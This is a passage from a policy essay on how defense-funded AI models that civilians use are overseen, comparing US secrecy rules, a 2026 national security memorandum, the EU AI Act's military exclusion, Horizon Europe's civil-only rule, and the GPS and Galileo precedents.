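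Poor records would matter more for shared computing. Under Henningsmoen's plan, a defense ministry would need to know which machines it owned, who used them and what each user's share cost. A department with the Pentagon's accounting problems would struggle to show that civilians had received the computing time Congress promised them.

### What the public can find out

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold classified material, company secrets and internal advice, among other things. The NSF also publishes a summary of each grant, with its recipient and amount, so a reader can learn the basics about a civilian AI project it funds without filing a request.

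The act can force the Pentagon to release records, but the process is slow. The public saw the department's 2025 agreements with AI companies only after The Intercept sued, more than a year after the companies had signed. By then, each company had released several new models.

Secrecy also limits what Congress knows. The Senate's defense spending bill includes money for the intelligence agencies, and much of the detail about their programs is classified. For a few very sensitive military programs, the defense secretary can restrict some information to the leaders of the defense committees. A hospital model would probably not qualify for this restriction, but a military version of it might, and most members of Congress would then vote on its budget without knowing what it did.

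The House bill would require unclassified annual reports on AI incidents, though officials could move details into a classified annex. A plan to modernize the networks for top-secret work, including their capacity for AI, would be classified, and the department could choose whether to write an unclassified summary. The reports and the plan would go to the defense committees, but the bill does not require officials to publish them.

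The opponents' best point about oversight is that most of the Pentagon's many overseers share an interest in military strength, and many of their findings stay among people with security clearances. A doctor or patient who relied on the model would have little chance to check the overseers' work.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gives the military and intelligence agencies their own duties. The memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), replaced the Biden administration's version. Two of its four priorities, "assurance" and "accountability", concern oversight.

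Assurance means that any AI an agency adopts must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The agency must test it and ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable it, block its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would rule out the kind of remote control over a deployed model that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having.

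Under the accountability rules, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for their staff's compliance. Like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, the surveillance rule adds little protection where the law is out of date.

The memorandum requires the Pentagon and other agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year. It must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require it to tell Congress. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the four priorities to become contract requirements, so an agreement to fund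 a civilian model with defense money might include them.

The Pentagon had until early September to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and the White House was to add a classified annex by the same date. Standard methods for testing AI were due in early October. White House officials would review them first, and agencies would publish them only "where appropriate".

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. That is a little unfair to the testing requirements, which are fairly specific. The weakness is enforcement, since the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue and nearly all the reporting goes up the chain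 of command to the White House, which wants faster adoption.

Congress could supply an outside check, and a statute would be harder to undo than a memorandum. The House bill would also require an updated weapons directive, but with reports to the defense committees twice a year through 2032. It would extend the policy to AI that recommends targets, even if a human fires the weapon. The Senate committee would write into law the review process, standards for human judgment, and a list of prohibited uses. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits in the final act.

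### In Europe, purpose decides

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who paid for the system or whether the user is an army or a private company.

The Dutch defense ministry might pay a company to develop a model that analyzes medical scans to determine which wounded soldiers need surgery first. The company might later find a civilian market for the model.

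| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| The army uses the model only for wounded soldiers | No | Nobody |
| The company sells it to a hospital in Utrecht | Yes, probably under the "high-risk" rules | The company, with some duties for the hospital |
| The army lends its copy to a civilian hospital during a flood | Yes, even for temporary use | Whoever uses it for the civilian purpose |
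| The army goes on using its own copy | Not for military use | Nobody |
| The company sells it to armies and hospitals from the start | Yes, apart from the armies' own use | The company |

The hospital sale would probably count as high-risk because software that guides treatment is usually a medical device. The company would have to manage risks, document its training data, keep logs, and let doctors oversee and override the model. An independent body would normally check compliance before the sale. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for products like medical devices until August 2028, so the date of the sale could determine whether they apply.

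The company's main difficulty might be proving that it had complied. If it had trained the model on classified scans from a war, the independent body might not be allowed to see those scans. The company might then have to train a second model on civilian data, which would use up much of what it had saved by taking the ministry's money. A careful contract would specify at the start which records the company could show to civilian regulators.

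The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A developer that sells one in the EU must document how it trained the model, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. If only the armed forces ever used the system, the act's regulators would have no role, and national parliaments, auditors and military lawyers would oversee it instead.

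EU law bars the European Defence Fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to attack. In that respect, a company with a grant from the fund faces a clearer restriction than one that builds a weapon with private money.

### Horizon's civil-only rule

Horizon Europe also judges research grants by their purpose. The program's law requires research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", and applicants must declare that theirs does. The rule concerns what the project is for, so a defense company can take part, and an army can later use the results. For example, a team could win a grant to find tumors in scans and publish its method, and a military laboratory could then use that method to find tanks, even though the team could not have proposed that use in its application.

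The rule also affects who checks the work. Scientists from many countries, most without security clearances, review the proposals, and the Commission publishes a description of each project. Reviewers would find it harder to judge a project openly if part of its value depended on a military need they could not see.

In January 2024 the Commission set out three options for the program's successor: keep the rule, drop it in selected parts of the program, or create a separate fund for dual-use research. In favor of change, it argued that keeping civilian and defense programs apart wastes money and slows the movement of ideas between them, because they often pay for similar technology. Universities wanted the programs to stay separate.

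National governments accepted "dual-use by design" in June 2026, which gave supporters of dual-use research the advantage. As of late 2026, the European Parliament and the governments still had to agree on the text of the law before the new EU program starts in 2028. Until then, the civil-only rule remains the norm for Horizon grants.

The AI Act's military exclusion and Horizon's civilian-only rule together discourage false labels better than either would alone. A company that calls its project purely military escapes the AI Act but can't get a Horizon grant. If it calls the project civilian, it may get the grant, but it will be subject to the act if it sells the product. "Dual-use by design" would weaken this deterrent, because a company could mention military uses without losing the grant.

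### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation allows an unusually close comparison of military and civilian control of the same technology. The Pentagon began developing GPS in 1973 and still funds and operates most of it. The EU built Galileo, which does much the same job, as a civilian program.

GPS satellites broadcast separate signals for civilian and military users. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had gone off course, President Reagan promised that civilians everywhere could use the system. But in 1990 the Pentagon began adding errors to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 meters.

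The policy had some strange results. During the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon had to switch the errors off because it was short of military receivers and many American soldiers were carrying civilian ones. The US Coast Guard, then part of the civilian Transportation Department, paid to broadcast corrections that removed most of the error the Pentagon was deliberately adding to the positions of ships near the coast.

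Civilian departments gained influence as more people came to depend on GPS. In 1996 President Clinton set up a board led jointly by the defense and transportation departments and said the deliberate errors in the civilian signal would end within ten years. The following year Congress used the NDAA to require the Pentagon to provide that signal continuously, worldwide and without direct fees. Clinton ended the errors in May 2000, which made civilian GPS up to ten times more accurate. The newest satellites can't add such errors. Since 2004 a committee led by the deputy secretaries of defense and transportation has advised on GPS policy.

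These changes support the conditional view better than most of the evidence from earlier defense programs does. The Pentagon kept paying throughout, but civilians got a much better service once a law backed civilian use and a civilian department had a say in decisions. They still had to wait about ten years for the full signal, which the Pentagon released only after it had found ways to jam GPS in a war zone without affecting the rest of the world.

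Europeans wanted Galileo partly to avoid depending on a navigation system that a foreign military could degrade. Planners expected it to cost a little over €3 billion and open in 2008, with private investors paying for two-thirds of the deployment. The investors would not accept the risk, and the partnership collapsed in 2007. The EU then took over the full cost. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016. By then, the EU had committed about €10 billion to the program up to 2020.

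The European Court of Auditors, the EU's civilian auditor, examined the failure of the Galileo partnership in a 2009 report. It found that officials had prepared the partnership badly and that governments had delayed decisions in order to protect their own industries. A defense program could have had the same trouble, as joint European fighter aircraft projects have. Galileo also lacked urgency because Europeans could use GPS for free in the meantime.

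Galileo has security uses even though it is under civilian control. It has an encrypted service for government users such as police and border guards, and each EU country can let its armed forces use it. EU governments can also order the system's operator to act in a security emergency. But the EU never deliberately degraded Galileo's public signal to preserve a military advantage.

The GPS comparison applies better to AI if a defense ministry hosts the model on its own computers. The ministry could then give civilians a weaker version, as the Pentagon did with GPS, or cut them off in a crisis. It could not do either to people who had already downloaded the weights. For a hosted model, the 1997 GPS law is a useful precedent, because Congress told the military what service to provide to civilians and left the military to pay for it.

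### Oversight that applies whoever pays

Some oversight applies regardless of who funds the model. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI examine those companies whether or not a customer is a defense ministry. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

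The broadest new arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord covers today's systems. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

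The accord covers all four companies that signed the Pentagon's 2025 development agreements, since xAI is now part of SpaceX. It could give civilian users some protection that does not depend on a defense contract. But each company is to choose and hire its own auditor before the minimum standards are due. An auditor without a security clearance also could not examine a classified version of a model.

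The White House is not a neutral supervisor either, because the same administration buys these companies' models for the military and wants them quickly. Those purchases give the companies a reason to meet the December deadline, but the administration might be lenient with a company whose model the Pentagon badly needed.
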